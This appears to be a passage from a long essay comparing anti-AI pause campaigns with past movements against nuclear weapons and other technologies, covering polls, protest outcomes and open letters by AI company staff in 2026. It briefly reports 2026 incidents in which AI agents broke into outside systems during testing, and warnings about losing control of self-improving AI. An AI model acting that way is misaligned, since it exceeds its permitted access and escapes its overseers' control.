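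Deepfakes (fabricated images and recordings of real people) are the easiest of these harms to see and attribute. The victim of a fake sexual image knows that someone made it and roughly how. The US Congress responded quickly, passing the Take It Down Act in 2025 with a House vote of 409 to 2. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. Like the 1963 treaty, it addressed the visible harm without restricting development of the technology.

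### Widespread concern, low priority

Many people tell pollsters they worry about AI, but few put it near the top of their list of problems. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, two of whose staff co-wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, 60 per cent about its effect on relationships and around 60 per cent about losing control of it. The last figure had held steady across several polls. A Reuters/Ipsos poll the same year found that 71 per cent of Americans feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Yet when Seismic's respondents named important problems without prompting, they put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

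Americans still choose nuclear war more often than AI when asked what threatens humanity. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) cites a 2023 YouGov poll that let Americans choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In that poll, 55 per cent chose nuclear war, 38 per cent climate change, and 17 per cent AI or robots. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad*, nuclear war was again the most common choice as the greatest threat to humanity, from a list that included AI. The Seismic and YouGov surveys predate the agent incidents of 2026, which may have narrowed the gap.

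People can give a high estimate of a risk they rarely think about, as Rethink Priorities' own research illustrates. Americans gave a median estimate of about 15 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1 per cent. If half the public really thought the chance was 15 per cent or more, one might expect AI to top every list of problems. Many respondents were probably putting a number on a question they had hardly considered.

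Extinction through superintelligence, as described, should score near the top of Slovic's dread scale, because it would be uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on everyone. The obstacle seems to be that people doubt it will happen. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, asked 4,800 Americans to rate different outcomes of AI on scales from 1 to 10. Respondents rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm, and AI as less capable of causing it, but rated the impact of the two about equally. Anti-nuclear campaigners had less to prove because, as Trippenbach and colleagues point out, people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions of them remembered the firebombed cities of the Second World War.

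AI's everyday benefits may also reduce dread. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who see a technology as useful tend to see it as less risky, a pattern that *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) takes as a starting point for studying AI. Families who drank milk contaminated by nuclear tests got no personal benefit from the tests.

### Which warnings mobilise people

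In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn at random from 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Each person did this 15 times, which gives a ranking of the messages against one another. Of the six themes the messages covered, jobs ranked first, children also scored well, and existential risk ranked last. Among 18-to-24-year-olds, existential risk ranked fourth.

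The test does not quite support the paper's conclusion that extinction is not an effective theme for engaging the public. It compared messages with one another and did not observe whether anyone signed a petition or went to a march. It also measured the average respondent, whereas a protest movement needs a committed minority. The rush to join PauseAI UK after Jacob Coxon's warning suggests that extinction may be a good theme for recruiting activists even if it persuades few other people.

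Critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm. Only one result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines expected the impact of immediate harms to be less serious, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of statistical significance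 after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

The experiments measured what individuals thought after reading a few headlines. Attention to extinction could still crowd out other work at governments, funders and newsrooms, because they have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, describes whether this happens as an open question and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas leave documented harms less visible. The findings are still good news for a coalition like Irreplaceable, whose members worry about different things, because warnings about extinction do not seem to make the public care less about jobs or children.

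### Can nearer harms stand in for fallout?

The argument that everyday AI harms can help pause campaigns is based on the role of fallout in the test ban campaign. Many of that campaign's leaders feared nuclear war above all, but fallout was a present danger they could use to reach people who did not think about war every day. By this argument, a teenager's death or the loss of an entry-level job could help pause campaigns reach people who do not think about superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend this strategy because they expect concern about everyday harms to raise AI's salience and create demand for broader regulation.

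Nuclear tests put strontium-90 into milk and helped to develop new weapons, so a single demand, to stop testing, addressed both the fear of fallout and the fear of the arms race. By contrast, the harms that people feel from AI come mostly from products already on sale. Halting work on more capable models would not make today's chatbots safer for children, restore the jobs that existing systems have replaced, or stop anyone making deepfakes with the tools they have. Age limits, labour protections and criminal penalties would address those harms more directly, and a government could adopt all of them while frontier development continued.

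Fallout also reached everyone who drank milk, whether or not they supported the tests, whereas most people can avoid companion chatbots, or believe they can. Slovic's research suggests that people tolerate a risk much more readily when they choose it.

Job loss is probably the best substitute. The threat is widespread, people do not choose it, and more capable models could plausibly make it worse, so a pause on development would at least limit future damage. But a campaign about jobs lacks both the fear of death and catastrophe and a measurement that ties individual job losses to AI.

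The agent incidents, by contrast, arose while companies were testing and training their most advanced models, so a pause would address their cause directly, but hardly anyone outside the affected organisations felt them. A similar incident that cut off people's electricity or emptied their bank accounts would be much more like nuclear fallout in both its source and the number of people it reached.

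## Acting before the harm has happened

An anticipatory movement opposes a technology that nobody has yet built or deployed. This is harder than protesting against an invisible harm such as fallout, which laboratories could measure. Members of an anticipatory movement have no harm to measure yet, so they have to argue from theory, early experiments, or the technology's similarity to something that has already hurt people.

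Most protest against nuclear weapons came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the marchers of 1958 and 1982 feared a repetition on a much larger scale. People who campaign against superintelligence fear something that has never happened. Several movements have succeeded before the harm they feared occurred, including two against new nuclear weapons, so the lack of a precedent does not rule out success.

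Acting early also has an advantage. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma that people can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many interests depend on it that changing course is slow and expensive.

### Nuclear weapons stopped before deployment

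In 1967 the US government decided to build Sentinel, a system of missiles that would destroy incoming warheads by setting off nuclear explosions near them. The Army chose sites on the edges of Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities. Suburban residents who had shown little interest in nuclear strategy objected to having nuclear warheads near their homes, and physicists from nearby laboratories came to their meetings to explain the risks. More than a thousand people attended one meeting in Reading, Massachusetts, in January 1969. Within two weeks the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, halted construction, which had barely begun.

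The residents got the missiles out of their suburbs, but they did not end the programme. In March President Nixon moved it to remote bases and renamed it Safeguard, and that August the Senate let it go ahead by a single vote. The Army finished one site, in North Dakota, and closed it in 1976.

The neutron bomb was a small hydrogen warhead designed to kill mainly by radiation, with less blast than other nuclear weapons. American laboratories had already designed and tested it when the Washington Post reported in June 1977 that the government was about to pay for its production. Opponents called it a bomb that killed people and spared property. In the Netherlands more than a million people signed a petition against it. The Soviet Union also ran a propaganda campaign against it, so the outcry was not entirely spontaneous. In April 1978 President Carter postponed production. West Germany's chancellor,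 Helmut Schmidt, had been unwilling to be the only leader in continental Europe to accept the weapon. Reagan ordered production in 1981 but kept the warheads in the United States.

Neither campaign had to persuade anyone that nuclear weapons kill. The weapons were new, but the fear was decades old.

### An airliner, gene splicing and a balloon

Opponents of the American supersonic airliner were warning of a harm that people could hear in advance. In 1964 the government flew military jets over Oklahoma City for about six months, producing up to eight sonic booms a day, to test whether residents would tolerate them. Thousands complained. More than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups lobbied against the aircraft. In March 1971, when Boeing was building prototypes with more than a billion dollars of public money, the Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop the funding. *Efficacy of AI Activism*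 (Harrison, 2023), a review of protests against technologies, suggests that technical problems and rising costs may have mattered more than the lobbying.

Researchers in the field proposed the moratorium on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments, such as inserting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that can live in the human gut. The technique was about two years old and had made nobody ill. Researchers kept to the request until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 replaced it with graded safety precautions. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines in June 1976. The following month the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while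 a panel of residents studied the risks.

This is the closest case to what many AI pause campaigns ask for. Scientists stopped one kind of work while they wrote rules for it, then resumed. But the public had little to do with the original moratorium, so it is better evidence that a pause can work than that protest can cause one.

SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering project, was meant to release a small amount of mineral dust from a balloon in the stratosphere. The researchers wanted to learn whether particles could safely reflect enough sunlight to cool the Earth. They planned a first flight in northern Sweden for 2021 that would test the equipment and release nothing. That February the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, and Swedish environmental groups demanded that Harvard cancel it. The groups feared what the flight would lead to, including catastrophic side effects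 and a weaker effort to cut emissions, but did not claim that the flight itself was dangerous. About a month later the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold. It never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

Harrison infers from the timing that the letter was probably the main cause. A British experiment called SPICE shows why timing matters. Its organisers postponed a test of a balloon and hose in September 2011, and an open letter against the test appeared later that day. More than 50 organisations eventually signed it. The organisers had expected opposition, but they also had a problem with a patent application by some of the engineers. The lead scientist gave the patent as the reason for cancelling the test in 2012.

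The objections have restrained universities more than others. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released sulphur particles from balloons in Mexico in 2022, but used less than 10 grams per flight.

### Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them. Several countries had been developing these weapons, and manufacturers were close to large-scale production by then. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told delegates that such a laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. The ICRC had held four expert meetings on the weapons between 1989 and 1991, and Sweden was among the states that pressed for new law. The ban became a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are excessively cruel or indiscriminate.

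*Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch memorandum to diplomats, describes how supporters argued for a ban on blinding lasers. The ICRC publicised photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, which linked the new weapon to one that people already abhorred. Supporters also argued that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most, after which terrorists and repressive governments would have the lasers too. Human Rights Watch thinks this argument helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had them. The organisation had itself campaigned for the ban, and in 2015 it wanted a similar one on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

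The campaign for that second ban started in April 2013. Goose, in *The need for a preemptive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons*, traces its model to the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof doubted that the laser ban was a good guide. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) draws on her own research and another scholar's to list twelve features that make a weapons ban more likely to work. For example, the weapon should be ineffective or replaceable, the ban should be narrow and clear, and other states should be able to spot violations. Blinding lasers fitted the list well, because armies could still dazzle an enemy temporarily and use lasers to aim or even to kill. Autonomous weapons had only one of the twelve features, enough public alarm to produce a campaign. They could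 do things no other weapon could, and nobody agreed where ordinary automation ended and full autonomy began.

Events since have mostly gone as she expected. In 2015 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. By 12 November 2026 it was warning, with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, of growing reports that armed forces were already testing and deploying them, according to its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The campaign began in anticipation of these weapons, which arrived before there was a treaty.

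Later that month the convention's member states met in Geneva, where seven of them, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that a group of government experts will recommend whether the accord should be binding, so a treaty remains possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had set no clear mandate to negotiate one.

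Lack of support was not the main problem. According to the ICRC, 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Stop Killer Robots gave its own count midway through the conference in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The movement has been more successful with smaller targets. In 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a centre with an arms company, and the university soon declared that it would not work on autonomous weapons. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) recounts the episode and identifies a difficulty for any movement that acts before the harm has happened. A ban was harder to argue for because there could be no figures on the people the weapons harmed until armies used them.

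### What the successes had in common

In nearly every success, opponents could aim at something small that an identifiable person or body could refuse. Laird could stop work on a few building sites, Carter could withhold production of one warhead, and the Senate could cut one budget line. Harvard's committee was considering a single flight. The laser ban needed many governments to agree, but it covered one narrowly defined weapon.

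Opponents could also usually appeal to a fear people already had. Gene splicing and geoengineering are partial exceptions, because most people had no experience of either. But the researchers worked largely in universities, depended on the good opinion of colleagues and had no product to sell. Harrison similarly argues, in discussing SCoPEx and SPICE, that universities are probably more sensitive to public pressure than companies with large sums invested.

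These features were not enough elsewhere. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, had the same sonic boom as the American aircraft and faced an organised campaign. But the two governments had signed a treaty with no provision for withdrawal, so pulling out could have meant heavy damages, and Concorde entered service in 1976. The 1983 West European campaign against new American missiles failed despite its narrow demand, because refusing them would have meant breaking a NATO commitment while the Soviet missiles stayed in place.

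This suggests that how much is lost by saying no matters more than how small the target is. Nixon could satisfy the suburbs by moving Sentinel, and Boeing still had ordinary airliners to sell. Generals gave up little when blinding lasers were banned. A ban on autonomous weapons would make them give up a capability they expect their enemies to have.

A successful refusal may also be temporary. Carter postponed the neutron bomb, but Reagan built it three years later, and biologists went back to the experiments they had put off. International bans can fail too. In 1899, before gas had become a weapon of modern war, governments agreed not to use shells that spread poison gas, but armies used gas on a huge scale between 1915 and 1918.

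### Harrison's estimates

In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman asks whether humanity has ever said no to a technology, and Harrison's review started from that question. Suleyman answers that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and printing nearly always spread. Harrison replies that these are the wrong comparison, because individual inventors developed most of them. A few rich companies develop frontier AI while governments compete, so a better comparison is with technologies that had powerful commercial or strategic backing and that people opposed because of future danger.

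For each case, Harrison estimates how much protest raised the probability of the outcome. A range of 30 to 60 means the outcome was 30 to 60 percentage points more likely with the protests than without them.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest (percentage points) | State of the technology at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger British climate policy, 2019 | 40–70 | In use worldwide |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30–60 | Experiment not yet begun |
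| Europe's halt to new approvals of genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 | Newly on the market |
| Reagan's move towards a "nuclear freeze" | 20–40 | Weapons deployed |
| Cancellation of SPICE | 10–30 | Experiment not yet begun |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power, 2011–23 | 10–30 | In use for decades |
| National bans on ozone-depleting chemicals, late 1970s | 5–25 | In use |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 | Weapons inherited from the Soviet Union |
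| Nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's move | 5–15 | Weapons deployed |
| Sweden's decision against a bomb, 1960s | 1–15 | Capability reached, no bomb built |
| Stricter international rules on ozone-depleting chemicals, from 1990 | 1–10 | In use |

These ranges are one author's judgement. Harrison spent two to four hours on each case, says that showing causation is difficult, and discloses having joined several AI protests. Harrison first defined protest's effect as 100 per cent minus the chance that the outcome would have happened anyway, but changed the definition after a reader objected that it overstated the effect, since the outcome may not have been certain even with protest. Some outcomes are loosely defined. Reagan never accepted a freeze, so the estimate for him must refer to his change of tone and his return to arms talks.

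Harrison also looked for technologies that people had restrained, which biases the table in protest's favour. Another reader pointed to a possible bias in the other direction. When protesters stop a technology early, people may later assume that it would have failed anyway and forget that anyone opposed it.

The three cases in which protesters acted before anyone had built or tested the technology they opposed are SCoPEx, SPICE and the Swedish bomb. They range from near the top of the table to near the bottom, so on Harrison's figures, at least, acting early neither guarantees influence nor rules it out.

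### Which side of the line AI is on

Hundreds of millions of people use current AI models, so a campaign against chatbots in schools is an ordinary protest against a product. A campaign to prevent superintelligence is anticipatory, because superintelligence does not exist. The pause campaigns fall in between. They ask companies not to build the next generation of models, which does not exist yet but would come from the same staff and computers as the products those companies already sell.

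Campaigners can draw evidence from current models, and the agent incidents of 2026 could help them as the Oklahoma City flights helped opponents of the supersonic airliner, by giving people a small sample of the harm in advance. The AI sample is less convincing, though. A fighter's sonic boom is the same phenomenon as an airliner's, but people can accept that today's agents broke into outside systems and still doubt that a later AI would escape human control altogether.

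Superintelligence is also a poor target for a ban because nobody agrees where today's systems end and superintelligence begins. Crootof made the same argument about autonomous weapons. Data centres are easier to target and, like the Sentinel sites, are large installations that their neighbours may not want. But most of those neighbours object to the power, water and land the centres use rather than to what companies will train there. A company that loses one site can build at another, much as Nixon moved the missiles.

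AI differs most from the successful cases in what refusal costs. Each new model replaces the one that currently earns a company its revenue, so a developer that stops, unlike Boeing, has no separate business to fall back on. Harrison suggests the best time to protest may have been the 2010s, when universities dominated AI research.

One reader thought geoengineering was the closest of Harrison's cases to AI, because people refused it before much testing, and refusing a human-level AI after its release might be too late. Harrison agreed about the timing but preferred the comparison to genetically modified crops, because companies had strong profit motives and there had been no disaster to warn people.

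Pause campaigns face both sides of Collingridge's dilemma at once, because the AI industry is already entrenched but the harm they fear most has not happened. They probably have the best chance of stopping steps that nobody yet depends on, such as a training run far larger than any before it, or handing AI research over to AI systems without human supervision. These chances are brief, because customers start to depend on a model once a company releases it.

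## Scientists who dissent

Outsiders can rarely tell when a company is about to start a much larger training run or hand its research over to AI systems, so they depend on insiders to tell them. The public depended on insiders even more in the summer of 1945, when hardly anyone outside the bomb project knew that an atomic weapon existed.

Experts who disagree with their government or employer can help a movement because they know things outsiders do not, such as how much damage a weapon would do or how often a safeguard fails. Officials who ignore protesters may agree to meet these experts, and people are more likely to believe a warning from someone who could lose money or a career by giving it. Nuclear scientists had all these advantages, but the US government still rejected most of their early advice.

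### Secret advice and open lobbying, 1945 to 1954

James Franck's committee finished its report on 11 June 1945. Its seven members proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many countries, in a desert or on a barren island, before it was used in war. They predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and spoil the chance of international control. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. On 16 June, four physicists who advised the government, among them J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

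Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the government to look into atomic bombs in 1939, petitioned President Truman in July 1945 not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Seventy scientists at the Chicago laboratory signed the petition. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, held it back until the start of August, and Truman probably never saw it. Secrecy rules kept the petition from the public, so the scientists could not appeal to anyone else.

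The scientists did much better once the bombing had made the subject public. Meyer notes that Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate from the bomb project, published an appeal for public engagement in *Science* that November. Albert Einstein told an interviewer in 1946, "To the village square we must carry the facts of atomic energy." *One World or None*, a collection of essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer and others, became a bestseller the same year, according to The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*. The scientists who lobbied against military control of atomic energy had an ally in Senator Brien McMahon, whose rival bill became law. Congress was still undecided, and its members needed someone to explain the subject.

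The scientists did not get everything they wanted. The 1946 act gave the armed forces a liaison committee alongside the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission and put nuclear research under strict secrecy, with background checks for anyone who needed access.

After the first Soviet test in August 1949, the commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight who attended advised against it. Six wrote that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide, and the other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in renouncing the bomb. Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, largely because he expected the Soviet Union to build the bomb anyway. Days later twelve physicists, including Hans Bethe, publicly asked the government to promise never to use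 the bomb first, but it did not. Bethe worked on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in 1952.

The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953 and held a hearing the following spring on his past Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance, and the majority cited his conduct over the bomb. The commissioners upheld the decision, but on the grounds of his character and associations. The ruling ended his career as a government adviser, and other scientists could see what might happen to them if they advised against a weapon the government wanted. The US government annulled the decision in 2022.

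### Petitions, private talks and a boycott

Scientists outside government risked less by dissenting. In May 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling drafted an appeal for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, arguing that their radiation harmed people everywhere. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries. That November the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began a pause in testing that lasted almost three years.

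The petition was not the only reason for the halt in testing. Soviet leaders had already announced a halt of their own in March 1958, and that summer experts from both sides had agreed that monitoring stations could detect most tests. But Pauling had shown that concern about fallout went well beyond a few dissidents. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee ordered him to name the people who had helped collect the signatures, and he refused. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1962, which the Nobel committee announced on the day the test ban treaty came into force.

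The Pugwash conferences were held in private and gave protesters little they could use in public. In 1955 Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto asking scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear war. Two years later 22 scientists, including Americans and Soviets, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran the meetings for many years, had left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. Participants took ideas home to their governments, including sealed seismic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that such contacts helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept limits on missile defence.

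Historians have described a drawback to this kind of influence. Paul Rubinson argues in *Redefining Science* (2016) that government pressure taught American scientists to confine themselves to technical questions. By 1963 the scientists officials listened to were mostly discussing whether instruments could detect a test. Pauling, who condemned the weapons on moral grounds, had a public following but little access to officials. Kelly Moore, in *Disrupting Science* (2008), finds a similar retreat outside government. Groups such as the St Louis committee that ran the tooth survey gave citizens information and left the political judgement to them. This protected the scientists from charges of partisanship, but they gave up arguing as scientists for a particular policy.

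In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois circulated a pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the faculty of the 20 leading physics departments. The programme still had more applicants than it could fund. But Congress gave it much less than Reagan asked for, and the signatories' judgement that the shield could not protect the population gave sceptical politicians an argument. The pledge was credible because signing it could cost people research money, though many signatories had never received any from the programme.

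In these cases, scientists had little effect when their advice stayed secret and a president feared a rival. They had more effect when Congress was undecided or non-scientists were pressing for the same thing.

### AI letters before 2026

The best-known early AI letter came from outside the companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No laboratory paused, and another signatory, Elon Musk, founded his own AI company that year.

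In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Later that month he and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed too. Signing was easy for them because the statement required no action from them.

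In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public, The Hill reported. Six of them stayed anonymous. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise in writing not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after press reports that May.

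In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until no one could understand or control the resulting systems, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

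The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list of signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The list had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatories.

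Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an estimate that the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI workforce. The estimate is based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, and the list includes recruiters and sales staff, so it does not measure the proportion of researchers who signed. Mowshowitz thinks the proportion was much higher among well-known people.

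He also thinks so many people signed because the request was mild. People could sign whether or not they wanted a slowdown now. One OpenAI signatory wrote that they were not in favour of stopping, while another, Leo Gao, described a deadly race that people could survive only by agreeing to slow down. Nate Soares, a partner in the San Francisco marches, called the statement "softpedaling". If some experts put a bridge's chance of collapse at 2 to 20 per cent and others put it above 90 per cent, he argued, officials would close the bridge immediately, and nobody would open a joint statement by saying how it could improve commutes.

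OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI.

The statement therefore differs from Szilard's petition, which opposed what the people in charge of the bomb were about to do. At OpenAI and Anthropic, staff and management were asking the government for the same thing. The signatories at Meta had a stronger claim to be dissenters. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival laboratories' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

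### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation brought so many people to PauseAI UK, was a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and on 8 September he wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he thought even a temporary halt to improving models' capabilities might be necessary.

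He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would cut corners.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Around the same time, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer.

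Pachocki then joined Hinton, Bengio, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and 17 others in a longer argument. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) examines whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Better software lets the same computers do more research, but each further advance is also harder to find. The paper compares the two effects with a number, *r*. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the gains and progress fades. If it is 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates.

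Chan and colleagues cite estimates that put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range once AI did all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. They acknowledge that the data are limited and that shortages of computing power, tasks that resist automation or long training runs could prevent this.

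Much of their evidence for how far automation has gone comes from the companies. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Outsiders cannot check such figures, and Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports of them. They also want ways to pause certain AI work, according to Olson (2026) in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. As in July, they did not ask for an immediate pause.

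The warnings have reached politicians. After Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned about losing control of self-improving systems, Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more of the companies' scientists would have to speak up before Congress acted, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. She called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, which is more than most of the company scientists have asked for.

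### Shares, resignations and staying on

The scientists of the Manhattan Project did not own shares in what they were building, but many of the signatories would lose money if a pause reduced the AI companies' value. A commentary in Common Dreams puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's founders and employees at $433 billion after the company's first day on the stock market. Arguing for a pause anyway should make the signatories more credible, but the money also gives them a reason to stay at their companies and to ask for something mild.

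Leaving is easier for an AI researcher than it was for a nuclear physicist, in at least one respect. The government controlled all American weapons research, so a scientist who lost clearance could not do that work anywhere. An AI researcher who resigns can join a competitor, a university or a campaign. But a resignation does little to slow the company, just as Rotblat's did not slow work on the bomb.

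Employees can achieve more by refusing together than alone. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, though the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. The employees wanted Google to give up one contract, whereas an Anthropic or OpenAI researcher who refused to build more capable models would be refusing the company's main work.

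Most of those who have issued warnings therefore keep building. Coxon, quoted at length in Croatian in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, says many people at OpenAI have not fully taken in what is at stake. He says people at Anthropic have, but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and so they must get there first. Bethe, too, worked on a weapon he had publicly opposed. This pattern limits what a movement can expect from insiders. Unlike the physicists of 1986, the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" promised nothing about their own work. If the 533 signatories at Anthropic had pledged not to automate AI research until the tools existed, the company would have found the statement much harder to endorse.

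### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Critics usually questioned the loyalty of nuclear scientists, but they more often question the sincerity of AI scientists. They say that a company that calls its product powerful enough to end the world is advertising it and attracting investors. Critics also accuse established companies of wanting rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. The Next Web quotes a simpler objection to the July statement from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "They could just stop."

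Coxon denied the first accusation in his resignation post: "This is not a marketing stunt." He told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still has shares in OpenAI, so he is not entirely disinterested, but he criticized OpenAI too. Hubinger's admission that his employer had no plan also makes little sense as marketing.

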